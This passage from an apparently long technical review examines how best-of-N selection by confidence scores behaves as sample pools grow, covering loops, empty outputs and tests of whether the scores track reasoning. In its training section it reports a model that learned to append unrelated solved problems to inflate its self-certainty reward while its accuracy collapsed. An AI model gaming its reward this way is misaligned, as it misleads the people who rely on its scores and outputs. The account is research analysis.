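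For right-or-wrong answers, a stronger result applies, in which the first term shrinks exponentially with N. The recommended number of samples is then proportional to C · log(R/ε). In the same model this is about 3.8, close to the actual optimum of 5. In practice, C and ε are both unknown for a new question, so a fixed N may be too small for one question and too large for another.

Confidence scores need to be rescaled before the bound makes sense, because an average log-probability of −0.1 isn't on the same scale as correctness. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores, so ε² can be computed after any rescaling that preserves their order, and the relevant ε² is the smallest value that such a rescaling can give.

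The experiments show the effects of both terms. Huang and colleagues drew 20,000 responses per question and resampled from them to simulate pools of different sizes. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, they first scored the samples with a small, 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the selected answer's score kept rising. With 8,192 samples per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, the selected answers were 5.6% less accurate than single samples.

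Better reward models avoided this on the same questions. With 8,192 samples, a 3-billion-parameter model raised accuracy by 12.1% and a 7-billion-parameter model raised it by 13.1%. The number of samples a pipeline can safely use therefore depends on how well it ranks the rare, top-scoring samples.

Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious rule called inference-time pessimism. It computes a cut-off score and picks at random among the samples above it, rather than always returning the top one. Each sample's chance of being picked is proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. They prove that extra samples can't push the rule's performance below a guaranteed level. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, the rule turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, which is within the margin of error. With stronger reward models, it was often no better than ordinary best-of-N, even though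 they tuned its main setting for the best result. They did not test it with a confidence score.

### How self-certainty performed with up to 64 samples

Kang and colleagues directly tested how a confidence score performs as N grows. They drew samples from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a temperature of 0.6, used the first 8, 16, 32 or 64 as the pool, and averaged the accuracy over five repetitions. The four benchmarks below have answers that can be compared, so a majority vote is possible. LiveBench-Math contains newer maths problems, chosen to reduce the risk that the model saw them in training, and CRUXEval-O asks for the output of short Python programs.

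| Benchmark | First valid answer | Self-certainty, N = 8 | Self-certainty, largest N | Vote, N = 8 | Vote, largest N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (up to 64) | 49.1% | 54.6% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| GSM8K (up to 64) | 82.1% | 87.3% | 88.9% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| CRUXEval-O (up to 64) | 42.9% | 45.4% | 45.8% | 47.6% | 50.4% |
| LiveBench-Math (up to 32) | 17.7% | 20.9% | 22.0% | 22.5% | 26.3% |

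Selection by self-certainty beat the first valid answer everywhere, and accuracy was higher with the larger pool on all four benchmarks. These results show no sign of the collapse seen in the 1% model. But between 73% and 84% of the total gain had come by N = 8, and on MATH the next 56 samples added only 2.1 points. The vote gained 4.8 points from the same 56 samples, so its lead over self-certainty grew from 4.0 to 6.7 points. Both methods gained more from extra samples on the harder levels of MATH.

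These results are averages over questions, so larger pools could have made the choice worse on some of them. The results also stop at N = 64, so they don't show which answers score highest in larger pools. A fault that occurs in one sample out of 10,000 would appear in at most about 0.6% of selections at N = 64, even if it always had the highest score.

Other confidence scores did less well than self-certainty on LiveBench-Math. Kang and colleagues tested perplexity, entropy, the exponential of entropy and a score based on Gini impurity, which measures how often two tokens drawn from the same distribution would differ. With every score except self-certainty, accuracy levelled off or declined after N = 16. This means that right samples stopped becoming more common towards the top of the ranking, or became rarer. Unfinished outputs can't explain this, because Kang and colleagues had already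 removed the samples without an answer.

The comparison covers one model on one benchmark, and they also used it to choose self-certainty as their main score. Picking the best of five scores on a benchmark tends to overstate how good the winner is, much as picking the best of several samples does. Self-certainty also improved with N on the other benchmarks, which is better evidence for it. It is less clear whether the four rejected scores would have levelled off there too.

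Self-certainty performed badly when Kang and colleagues grouped the MATH samples by final answer, averaged the scores in each group and chose the answer with the highest average, instead of choosing the most confident sample. Accuracy was 46.9% at N = 8, already lower than from taking the first valid answer, and fell to 32.9% at N = 64.

The reason is that an average is steadier in a large group than in a small one. Suppose that 40 of 64 samples reach the right answer and the other 24 each reach a different wrong answer. Let the scores follow bell curves of equal width, with the right samples half a standard deviation higher on average. The right answer's average will be close to +0.5, while the best of the 24 wrong answers, each supported by one sample, will typically score about +1.9. The right answer has the highest average less than once in a thousand pools. Picking the single most confident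 sample does much better, because the best of the 40 right samples typically scores about +2.7. As N grows, the pool contains more of these lone answers, and one of them is more likely to have an extreme score. (Rank-weighted voting, which Kang and colleagues recommend instead, gives an answer credit for every sample that supports it.)

On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, selection by self-certainty improved as N grew for both the small Llama model and the larger Qwen coding model. Kang and colleagues plotted these results without stating the figures. They compared selection with greedy decoding, but amplification is better judged against a random sample. A random sample can be better or worse than the greedy output, so beating greedy decoding doesn't fully establish that selection helped.

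They also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that writes long traces before answering, on the medium-difficulty problems in MATH. The first valid answer was right about 81% of the time. Self-certainty reached 83.3% at N = 4, 83.7% at N = 16 and 84.1% at N = 64, while the vote reached 83.6%, 86.5% and 87.6%. This was a single run, so the small rises for self-certainty may be due to chance, but the vote's 3.5-point lead at N = 64 is less likely to be.

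### Why the vote gains more from extra samples

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*. They treat the vote share and the model's own probability as two estimates of whether an answer is right, and split each estimate's error into two parts.

Let p be the probability that a single sample reaches a particular answer, and let z be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The vote share is the fraction of the N samples that reach the answer. Its expected squared distance from z is

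p(1 − p)/N + (p − z)²

The first part is the *estimation error*, which arises because a finite pool gives only a rough estimate of p. The second is the *model error*, which would remain even with unlimited samples. For a right answer with p = 0.4, the estimation error is 0.24 with one sample, 0.015 with 16 and 0.004 with 64, while the model error stays at 0.36. Drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, which makes errors more likely when that answer is wrong.

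For the model's own probability, p is instead the probability of one exact text. The estimate equals p if that text turns up in the pool and zero if it doesn't. Its expected squared error is

(1 − p)^N · p(2z − p) + (p − z)²

The paper calls this method perplexity, but the formula uses the probability of the whole text without dividing by length. The method's estimation error shrinks exponentially with N, whereas the vote's shrinks only in proportion to 1/N. This advantage is rarely large for long outputs. A text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability p of about 0.000027. After 64 samples, the exponential factor in the error, (1 − p)^N, has fallen only from 1 to 0.998. Zhou, Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage fades when probabilities are low.

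The model error is a bigger problem. If that 100-token text is right, its model error is (0.000027 − 1)², or almost 1. The probability of a whole text is close to zero whether its answer is right or wrong, so it is a very poor estimate of correctness. Zhou, Tan and colleagues also prove that the vote's model error is no larger than the probability method's. Their proof assumes unlimited samples and that every wrong reasoning path leads to a different wrong answer, but in practice different wrong paths often lead to the same one.

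Squared error measures how close an estimate comes to 0 or 1, so it is more like a test of calibration than of ranking. The theory therefore explains why vote shares are better estimates of correctness, but is less useful for predicting how often the top sample is right.

Their experiments support this, since the vote was usually, but not always, more accurate. Each cell below gives the accuracy of selection by the model's probability, then the accuracy of the vote. MathOdyssey, OlympiadBench and AIME are sets of difficult maths problems.

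| Model and samples per question | MATH | MathOdyssey | OlympiadBench | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Math-Plus 7B, 64 or 128 | 47.0 / 50.6 | 27.4 / 28.3 | 7.3 / 11.1 | 6.0 / 9.4 |
| DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, 64 or 128 | 42.5 / 53.3 | 22.3 / 36.7 | 5.9 / 11.3 | 3.4 / 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 16 | 81.8 / 82.0 | 60.0 / 57.2 | 21.7 / 21.9 | 72.9 / 70.4 |

The probability method beat the vote on two of the four benchmarks with the R1 model and nearly matched it on the other two. One possible reason is that Zhou, Tan and colleagues computed the probability for this model only from the text after its thinking, which is usually a short summary of the solution. Another is that they drew only 16 samples, which gave the vote less chance to pull ahead. The experiment changed the model, the scored text and the number of samples at once, so it doesn't show whether either explanation is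 right.

### More right answers in the pool, but no better choice

Oracle accuracy rises with N because adding samples can't remove a correct one from the pool. A selection rule becomes more accurate only if it can find the correct samples that the larger pool adds. Xi and colleagues tested this on factual questions by choosing the sample that their hidden-state probe scored highest.

For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, oracle accuracy rose from 86.0% with 16 samples to 87.9% with 32. The accuracy of the probe's choice stayed at 77.8%, and the vote's accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.1%. The gap between the probe's choice and the oracle grew from 2.4 points with two samples to 10.1 points with 32.

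The same pattern appeared on three other sets of factual questions and with a second model, Ministral-3-8B. The single-sample figures below come from a separate run with 10 samples per question, so the gains over them are approximate.

| Model and dataset | Single sample | Highest probe score, N = 32 | Vote, N = 32 | Oracle, N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 72.9% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 87.9% |
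| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 31.5% | 30.6% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 44.0% | 45.8% | 49.2% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | 6.6% | 7.4% | 7.7% | 24.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 66.4% | 71.7% | 72.8% | 84.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B, EntityQuestions | 20.7% | 23.1% | 23.7% | 36.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, NQ-open | 37.0% | 40.6% | 40.5% | 63.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B, SimpleQA | 6.1% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 26.2% |

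Selection helped a little in every row but never came close to the oracle. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, Qwen3-14B produced at least one right answer for about a quarter of the questions, but the probe chose a right one for only 7.4%. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses that no score could be expected to separate from wrong ones.

The flat result on TriviaQA is less surprising because the questions that gain a right answer in a larger pool usually gain only one. If the first 16 samples are all wrong and a right one appears among the next 16, it usually has to outrank 31 wrong ones. Chance would put it first about 3% of the time. The probe's within-question AUROC for Qwen3-14B was 0.650, which would put the lone right sample first about 9% of the time if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. Going from 16 samples to 32 raised oracle accuracy by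 1.9 points, or 19 questions in a thousand. At that rate the probe would pick the right answer for about two of those 19, and losing two questions elsewhere would cancel the gain.

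## Repetitive, empty and unfinished outputs that score as confident

The amplification limit bounds how common a fault can become after selection, but it doesn't determine which faults get high scores. Repetition is the best-documented high-scoring fault. Some scores also favour empty or unfinished outputs, for different reasons.

### How a loop raises an average

Once a phrase has appeared twice, its first words are strong evidence that the rest will follow, so a language model usually gives the next copy a higher probability than the last. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). For the vast majority of phrases they tried, the probability rose with each repetition, regardless of the phrase's length and even when they picked it at random instead of taking it from human writing.

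Suppose a weak solution has 200 tokens and an average log-probability of −0.40. The model then gets stuck repeating a ten-token sentence. Its tokens average −0.50 in the first copy, −0.10 in the second, −0.02 in the third and −0.002 in every later one.

| Copies of the sentence | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 24 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability of the sample | −0.400 | −0.405 | −0.375 | −0.288 | −0.197 | −0.109 |

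The first copy lowers the average slightly, because a new sentence is less predictable than the solution was. Every later copy raises it. From the 24th copy on, the weak solution outranks a better solution to the same question that has an average of −0.20 and no loop, although the weak solution's reasoning hasn't changed.

The model also tends to stay in a loop like this. At a log-probability of −0.002 per token, it completes another copy of the sentence 98% of the time, so the loop runs for about 50 more copies on average. If the probabilities keep rising, the loop may run until the sample hits the pipeline's token limit. If the loop starts before the model has stated an answer, the sample won't contain one. Starting later only adds useless text after the answer.

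The total log-probability doesn't have this weakness, because it falls from −80 to −87.3 over the 60 copies. However, it favours outputs that are too short.

Using the average log-probability also penalises a sample only slightly for stopping halfway. Suppose the model breaks off a solution after 200 tokens averaging −0.20, and the token that ends the text had a probability of only 0.001. That token contributes −6.9 but lowers the average only to −0.23. If the pipeline's token limit cuts the sample off instead, there is no improbable end token, so the interruption adds no penalty.

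### What older research found

The idea that a model's most probable text can be bad comes from research on decoding, much of it from 2019 and 2020. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found an extreme case in machine translation. They wrote a search algorithm that is guaranteed to find the translation with the highest total log-probability, and ran it on 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of them, the most probable German translation was empty. With a larger model, this fell to 25.8%. With the smaller model, the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens.

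An empty translation can outscore a good one because the score is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so longer outputs tend to score lower. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to stopping immediately, the empty translation scores −6.9. A good 40-token translation whose tokens each have probability 0.8 scores −8.9. Averaging over tokens reverses the order, because the empty output stays at −6.9 while the good translation rises to −0.22.

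When Stahlberg and Byrne divided by length, their exact search returned translations of about the right length. These translations scored 36.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while the best result from ordinary decoding was 37.0. They conclude that dividing by length doesn't repair the underlying model. The evidence for that is weak, because ordinary decoding's score also dropped, to about 36.3, when it divided by length.

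A model can write well and still have an empty text as its most probable output. Yoshida (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argues that a tiny amount of highly predictable junk in the training data is enough to cause this. If one training document in a thousand is blank, and the rest are spread evenly over a million different good texts, the blank document is about a thousand times as probable as any single good text. A random sample is still blank only 0.1% of the time, but a rule that returns the most probable of several samples will pick a blank whenever the pool contains one.

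As a remedy, Yoshida also tested searching for the most probable text of a given length. For translation models and general language models, these texts were more fluent and on-topic than the most probable texts found without a length constraint. This suggests that favouring high probability does less harm once a pipeline has ruled out the known kinds of bad output.

Loops reappear in longer texts. Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to continue the openings of web pages, generating 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a passage as looping if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens repeated at least three times. Beam search, one of the methods, keeps the few most probable partial texts at every step, so it searches for probable text more thoroughly than greedy decoding does.

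| Source of the text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.7% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.9% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.9% |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens | 6.88 | 0.8% |
| Human writing | 12.38 | 0.3% |
| Top-p sampling, 95% | 13.13 | 0.4% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.2% |

Human writing was much less predictable than the text from greedy decoding or beam search. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, and so don't write text in which every word is the expected one. Beam search looped less than greedy decoding, partly because its texts were shorter. When it tracked 64 or more partial texts at once, the highest-scoring output was one that ended immediately, as with the translation models.

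That table compares decoding methods, whereas top-confidence selection ranks samples from a single method. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) come closer to that situation in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. They asked crowdworkers to rate 100 continuations from a GPT-2 model, covering a wide range of likelihoods, on a five-point scale. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern they call the *likelihood trap*. For one prompt, a continuation they label reasonable had a log-probability of −74, while another that mostly copied the prompt back had −14.

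In the main experiments, every continuation was exactly 30 tokens long, so ranking by the total or by the average gives the same order. The turning point is about −1.9 per token. This is a rough estimate, because the plot has only 20 points, each averaging five texts.

Fewer than 0.5% of random samples lay beyond the turning point, so someone reading single samples would rarely notice the problem. But these samples have the highest likelihoods by definition, so picking by likelihood reaches the amplification limit, selecting one whenever the pool contains one. At a rate of 0.5%, that would happen in 7.7% of selections from pools of 16 and 27% from pools of 64. Not all of the selected samples would be bad, since ratings decline gradually past the turning point.

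The percentages from this period are weak evidence about current models. GPT-2 was not trained to answer questions, and Stahlberg and Byrne's search can find outputs that a pool of 64 samples would almost never contain. A long enough run of near-certain tokens still raises the average of any model's sample, but how often models fall into loops and how high the looping samples rank may have changed.

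### Evidence from newer models

Kang and colleagues took 64 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on level 4 MATH problems and looked at those without an extractable answer. These samples often repeated themselves, stopped early or ran too long. Ranking by perplexity favoured them, while self-certainty gave them lower scores than it gave correct answers.

Both findings combine samples from many questions. Hard questions probably produce more samples without an answer and lower confidence in general, which would reduce the confidence scores of those samples. This makes it more striking that perplexity still rates them as more confident, and it could explain some of self-certainty's apparent success in giving them low scores.

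One possible reason self-certainty might resist loops lies in its formula. At each position, the score depends mainly on how far the leading token's logit lies above the average logit of the whole vocabulary. A loop can make the next token almost certain just by lowering the logits of its few close rivals, which barely changes that gap. Kang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Their accuracy figures don't measure the risk either, because they removed the samples without an answer before selecting. The results for perplexity would presumably have been worse without this step, but we don't know by how much.

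Removing such samples would not have helped with the loops that Pathak and colleagues found in Phi-4-Reasoning, because the loops came after the answer. They print three examples from the model's most confident tenth of outputs. In one, the model correctly divides 249 pages by 3 days to get 83 pages a day, then generates about 8,600 characters of repeated statements that it will produce the final answer. In another, on a graduate-level physics question, it picks the right option without deriving it and then repeats itself for about 6,000 characters.

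The third example is a word problem about howling wolves. The model works out 120 seconds, converts this to 2 minutes, writes "Final answer: 20 minutes" and then repeats itself for about 8,000 characters. Pathak and colleagues count all three answers as correct, but an automatic grader and a reader can easily disagree about which answer a sample like the third gives.

The paper describes such traces as common among the model's confident ones but doesn't count them, so the rate is unknown. It describes the pattern for only one of the nine models tested. The prompt included two worked examples, and a different prompt or stopping rule might change how often the loops appear.

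These loops scored surprisingly well, given that the researchers' score averages the probabilities of only the least probable tenth of a trace's tokens and so should ignore predictable text. But a loop lengthens the trace, which makes that tenth larger. The tenth then takes in more of the solution's confident tokens, which raise the average even though the loop tokens themselves are not included. Suppose a 200-token solution has 20 tokens with probability 0.2 and 180 with probability 0.9. The lowest tenth consists of the 20 uncertain tokens, so the score is 0.2. If a loop then adds 600 near-certain tokens, the lowest tenth grows to 80 tokens, 60 of them from the confident part of the solution, and the score rises to 0.73.

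Scores computed from the end of a trace may be even more vulnerable to loops. At roughly four characters per token, a loop of 8,000 characters is about 2,000 tokens long, so if a trace ends in one, a tail-confidence score over the last 2,048 tokens would be based almost entirely on the loop.

### What happens when a model trains on the score

Selection puts fairly weak pressure on a score, since it can only choose among samples the model has already written. Training puts much more pressure on it, because the model can learn to write samples that score well. Kang and colleagues had suggested that a model can't raise its self-certainty by padding its reasoning. They and other researchers later tested the score under the pressure of training.

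In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used self-certainty as the only reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In the main setup, a small Qwen model wrote seven solutions to each maths problem. Training then made solutions with above-average self-certainty for that problem more likely and the others less likely. The model never received the right answers.

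In one version, a fixed copy of the original model computed the scores. After about 100 updates, or roughly 22,000 scored solutions, the model learned to add a second, already solved problem after its answer to the first. Its outputs became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The added mathematics was unrelated to the question but scored as confident, so it could raise the average by outweighing the less certain text, just as a repetitive loop can. Padding can therefore inflate self-certainty, though this rarely happens in ordinary samples.

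Zhao and colleagues prevented this by computing the scores with the current version of the model, so that the scorer changed along with the model it scored. Training then remained stable, which they attribute to the changing scorer. The trained model's self-certainty also separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than the self-certainty of a model trained with an answer key did. However, maximising self-certainty directly, without comparing solutions in a group, again led to inflated scores and a collapse.

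The same experiments also provide evidence for self-certainty. Before training, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, mostly produced repetitive nonsense and solved 0.2% of the GSM8K problems. After training with the updated scorer, it solved 71.1%, and the nonsense had largely disappeared. If its repetitive outputs had scored highest on self-certainty, training should have made them more common.

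Entropy did worse as a reward. Training to minimise it caused what Zhao and colleagues call a catastrophic collapse. That fits with entropy being more vulnerable to predictable text. But random rewards also caused a collapse in their tests, so the collapse alone doesn't show that loops caused it.

Selection alone can't teach a model to pad its answers, but the model may learn to do so if a team repeatedly trains it on its own most confident samples, especially if an old version of the model keeps scoring them.

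### Countermeasures and their costs

The easiest safeguard is to discard samples without a readable answer before ranking the rest. A pipeline that checks only the winner may have to discard the one sample it chose. Filtering can also remove correct solutions. Kang and colleagues say that most of the samples they removed had failed to follow the formatting instructions, and some of those may have contained a correct solution. The check also needs a task with a recognisable answer. A pipeline can test whether a program runs, but there is no equivalent test for an essay. Nor does the check address padding after the answer, as in the Phi-4-Reasoning examples and the appended maths problem.

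Discarding samples that hit the token limit takes just as little compute and removes many endless loops. On hard questions, however, it also removes long attempts that needed more tokens, so hasty attempts may make up more of what remains.

The pipeline can exclude padding after the answer by computing the score only up to the point where the answer appears, but that point can be hard to identify. Pathak and colleagues show a trace in which a small DeepSeek model first arrives at 15, expresses doubt, recalculates several times and ends with the right answer, 23. Stopping at the first answer would leave out the reasoning that produced 23, while stopping at the last would include the repetitions whenever a loop keeps restating the answer. A reasonable compromise is to find the sample's final answer and stop where it first appears, although a number such as 2 may turn up earlier for some other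 reason. Loops that begin before the answer still count towards the score.

Another option is to reject samples that contain repeated word sequences. The rule used by Holtzman and colleagues is easy to apply and flagged only 0.3% of human passages. Mathematics and code contain more repetition than web pages, so a legitimate table or a sequence such as 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 could trigger it. A rule that required more repetition would make fewer such mistakes but miss more loops. Small changes in wording can also hide a loop. The wolves trace alternates between "I'll produce answer" and "We'll produce answer", so a check for exact copies may miss it if the alternation is irregular. The rule also doesn't catch early stopping or an appended problem.

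The pipeline can instead score each sample by its least confident segment. Appending a loop can't raise the minimum over the existing windows, so a weak stretch that fills a whole window still lowers the score. This works only if the window is shorter than the solution. If a 200-token solution comes before a long loop and the windows are 1,024 tokens long, every full window is mostly loop. Averaging the least confident tenth of the windows brings back the dilution problem, because a longer trace has more windows. Short windows avoid both problems, but they make the score noisier, so one unusual word can decide the ranking.

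Zhang and colleagues took the most direct approach and discarded samples whose likelihood was above the point where human ratings began to fall. This requires collecting human ratings, and the cut-off is unlikely to transfer to another model, task or length. In mathematics, it could discard correct answers, since routine calculations are also very predictable. Zhang and colleagues' decoding method, which favoured likely samples below the cut-off, still did worse than ordinary sampling methods, so removing the most extreme samples was not enough to make likelihood a good guide to quality.

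Replacing the confidence score with a trained grader doesn't always solve the problem. Pathak and colleagues tried a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Phi-4-Reasoning had the highest average score of the nine models across all traces, because each repeated step was valid by itself. When they scored only the most confident traces, using the score of the last step, the ranking of the models agreed much better with their judge model's.

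## Whether the most confident samples are soundly reasoned

A pipeline that filters out loops and unfinished outputs can still return a tidy solution whose steps don't support its answer. If the answer is right, checking the answer won't reveal the problem. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges marked model-written mathematical proofs as correct or incorrect and explained why. Requiring a correct proof instead of just a correct final answer lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 by almost 30% and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8%.

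Those figures don't involve confidence scores. To test whether picking by confidence makes the problem better or worse, researchers have broken up the reasoning to see whether the method then chooses less well, and have graded the reasoning in the most confident samples.

### Breaking up the reasoning

If a confidence score tracks the logic of an argument, it should select answers less accurately when that logic is broken. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested this with ten samples per question from three open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini. The questions came from five benchmarks. MATH-500 (500 of the MATH problems) and GSM8K require worked-out answers. The other three are multiple choice: GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, LogiQA tests logic, and AR-LSAT contains puzzles from the American law-school entrance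 exam.

Kim and Kim scored each sample by self-certainty, average log-probability and entropy, and recorded how often the top sample had the right answer. Then they scored the same samples again under five kinds of disruption:

- *Masking.* They split each trace into steps at its punctuation marks and scored every step separately. The model could see the question and the current step, but none of the earlier steps. A stronger version hid the question too.
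- *A small scorer.* Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, computed the probabilities in place of the model that wrote the sample. It writes fluent sentences but is poor at following long arguments.
- *Shuffling.* They put the steps in random order.
- *Paraphrasing.* GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reworded each step separately without changing its meaning.
- *Truncation.* They scored only the beginning of the trace.

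Masking replaces log p(token | question, earlier steps, this step so far) with log p(token | question, this step so far). If a step reads "so x = 4", the scoring model's input no longer includes the equation that x came from. Every test changes only the sample's score, not its final answer.

The table gives the accuracy of selection by self-certainty. The first three rows are averages over the five benchmarks.

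| Model and benchmark | Undisturbed | Earlier steps hidden | Question hidden too | Small scorer | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, average | 51.8% | 50.0% | 49.4% | 46.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama, average | 32.0% | 29.7% | 28.4% | 28.3% | 30.1% |
| Phi, average | 32.3% | 32.1% | 32.1% | 30.7% | 34.6% |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 95.6% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 95.0% | 95.6% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 36.4% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 36.1% | 36.4% |
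| Qwen, GPQA-Diamond | 52.0% | 45.5% | 42.9% | 32.8% | 44.4% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 46.2% | 39.4% | 36.4% | 36.8% | 41.4% |

Kim and Kim report an average loss of under 1% and conclude that the scores mainly measure local fluency and how familiar the text looks. The average losses in this table are somewhat larger. Across the three models, they were 0.5 points for shuffling, 1.5 for masking, 2.1 for masking the question as well, and 3.5 for the small scorer. These losses are still small for such drastic changes. Choosing answers by a score computed without the question or any earlier step worked almost as well as using a score computed from the whole text.

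But many of the individual scores could not have fallen much. Qwen got 95.6% on MATH-500, so nearly any choice among its samples would have been right. On AR-LSAT, where guessing among five options gives 20%, the three models scored between 15.7% and 22.6% before any disruption. The losses were often larger where accuracy was well away from both chance and 100%, though there were exceptions, such as Qwen doing slightly better on LogiQA after shuffling. Llama lost between 5 and 10 points on MATH-500, depending on the disruption, and Qwen lost between 7 and 19 on GPQA-Diamond. Earlier steps seem to carry some useful information in these cases.

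The GSM8K results are suspicious. One model solved 96% of competition problems but only 36% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. The Llama model scored 30.1% on GSM8K here, while Kang and colleagues got 82.1% from the same model without any selection. The most likely explanation is that the automatic grader failed to recognise many right answers. If it marked every sample for a question wrong, no disruption could change the result for that question.

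Kim and Kim tested paraphrasing and truncation only with Qwen on MATH-500, so both tests had the same limited room to show an effect. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, or one question in 500. When they scored only the beginning of each trace, selection by self-certainty was about as accurate as before, while selection by log-probability or entropy was slightly more accurate than with longer portions. The cut-offs ran from 1,000 to 30,000 tokens, but Kim and Kim compare them with an average output length measured in characters, which was 22,000. At about four characters per token, that is only 5,500 tokens, so many of the cut-offs would not have shortened a typical trace.

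### Numbers that disagree

A revised version of the paper mixes old and new results. The small scorer lowered Qwen's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 3.86 points according to the text, but by 19.2 points (from 52.0% to 32.8%) according to the main table.

The text and the table differ partly because the text averages three scores and the table covers only self-certainty. In the first version's appendix, self-certainty fell from 52.0% to 45.0% and entropy from 40.4% to 33.8%, while log-probability rose from 36.4% to 38.4%, an average loss of 3.86 points. The averaging doesn't explain why self-certainty is 45.0% in one version and 32.8% in the other. The revised appendix gives different figures again, 61.1% and 58.6%. It also puts Qwen at about 96% on GSM8K, which suggests that Kim and Kim regraded the answers and supports the idea that the 36% was a grading fault. The revised main tables keep the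 old figure.

Averaging the three scores also hides that some rise while others fall. The next table averages the numbers in the first version's appendix over all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Score | Undisturbed | Shuffled | Small scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 38.7% | 38.3% | 36.5% |
| Entropy | 37.1% | 37.4% | 35.7% |
| Average log-probability | 33.7% | 34.7% | 36.6% |
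| Mean of the three | 36.5% | 36.8% | 36.3% |

With the small scorer, the mean accuracy hardly changes because selection by self-certainty and entropy gets worse while selection by log-probability gets better. All three end up at nearly the same accuracy. This pattern would be expected if the disruption only made the scores noisier. Noise makes any selection rule more like a random choice, so it lowers accuracy for scores that do better than random and raises it for those that do worse. Log-probability probably did worse than random for Llama on MATH-500, where selecting by it gave a right answer only 21% of the time, against 46% for self-certainty.

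Testing this explanation requires knowing how accurate a randomly chosen sample is. Suppose choosing samples by a score gives 40% accuracy, which falls to 39% when the steps are shuffled. If a random sample is right 30% of the time, the score keeps nine-tenths of its benefit, so the order of the steps hardly mattered. If a random sample is right 39% of the time, the same one-point drop removes the whole benefit.

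Kim and Kim say that accuracy stayed well above random selection, but they give only one random baseline, 23.9% for Phi on GPQA-Diamond. In their main table, self-certainty gets 21.7% there before any disruption, so it was already no better than random selection. For Llama on MATH-500, Pathak and colleagues provide a rough baseline. They got 38.0% from ordinary samples of the same model on the same problems, with a different prompt. If Kim and Kim's samples were about as accurate, hiding the earlier steps removed most of self-certainty's benefit, since accuracy fell from 46.2% to 39.4%. That would mean self-certainty is sensitive to hiding those steps, at least for this model and benchmark.

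### What it means if order doesn't matter

If better data confirmed that shuffling makes no difference, that would show that local signals alone can rank samples about as well as the full score does, but not that unsound traces outrank sound ones.

Suppose six samples for a problem contain the line "12 × 15 = 180" and four contain "12 × 15 = 190". A model will usually give "180" a much higher probability than "190" after "12 × 15 =", wherever the line appears. A score based on these probabilities can therefore favour the six correct samples even after shuffling. Although the score uses only local information, it detects a real error in the reasoning. However, a trace that sets up the wrong equation and then solves it perfectly contains no such line, so a purely local score does not penalise it.

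Kim and Kim disrupted all ten candidates for a question in the same way, so any local cues that favoured the soundly reasoned ones before could still favour them afterwards. A more direct test would put an intact trace and its shuffled copy in the same pool and compare their scores. Their outcome measure is also the accuracy of the final answer, which doesn't show whether the reasoning behind a right answer was good. Accuracy could also stay the same even if the pipeline chose different samples.

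The experiment undermines the common assumption that a high confidence score means an argument has passed a logical test. If a score works about as well without information about how the steps connect, it does not measure whether they connect.

### Subtracting the local part

Kim and Kim propose a score meant to isolate the connections between steps. They compute the ordinary confidence score R, compute it again with masking to get R̂, and subtract part of the second from the first:

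contrastive score = R − α · R̂, with α = 0.5

If R measures fluency plus connection and R̂ measures fluency alone, subtracting should leave more of the connection.

The evidence that this helps is poor. In the first version, the contrastive score based on self-certainty averaged 39.1%, against 38.7% for plain self-certainty. It scored higher on three of the five benchmarks and lower on two. In that version's appendix, which compares accuracy at different values of α, its lead at α = 0.5 is below 0.1 points when averaged over the three models, and plain self-certainty is ahead for both Qwen and Llama. In the revised version's results table, the contrastive score is behind self-certainty on all five undisturbed benchmarks, although the text still says that it wins.

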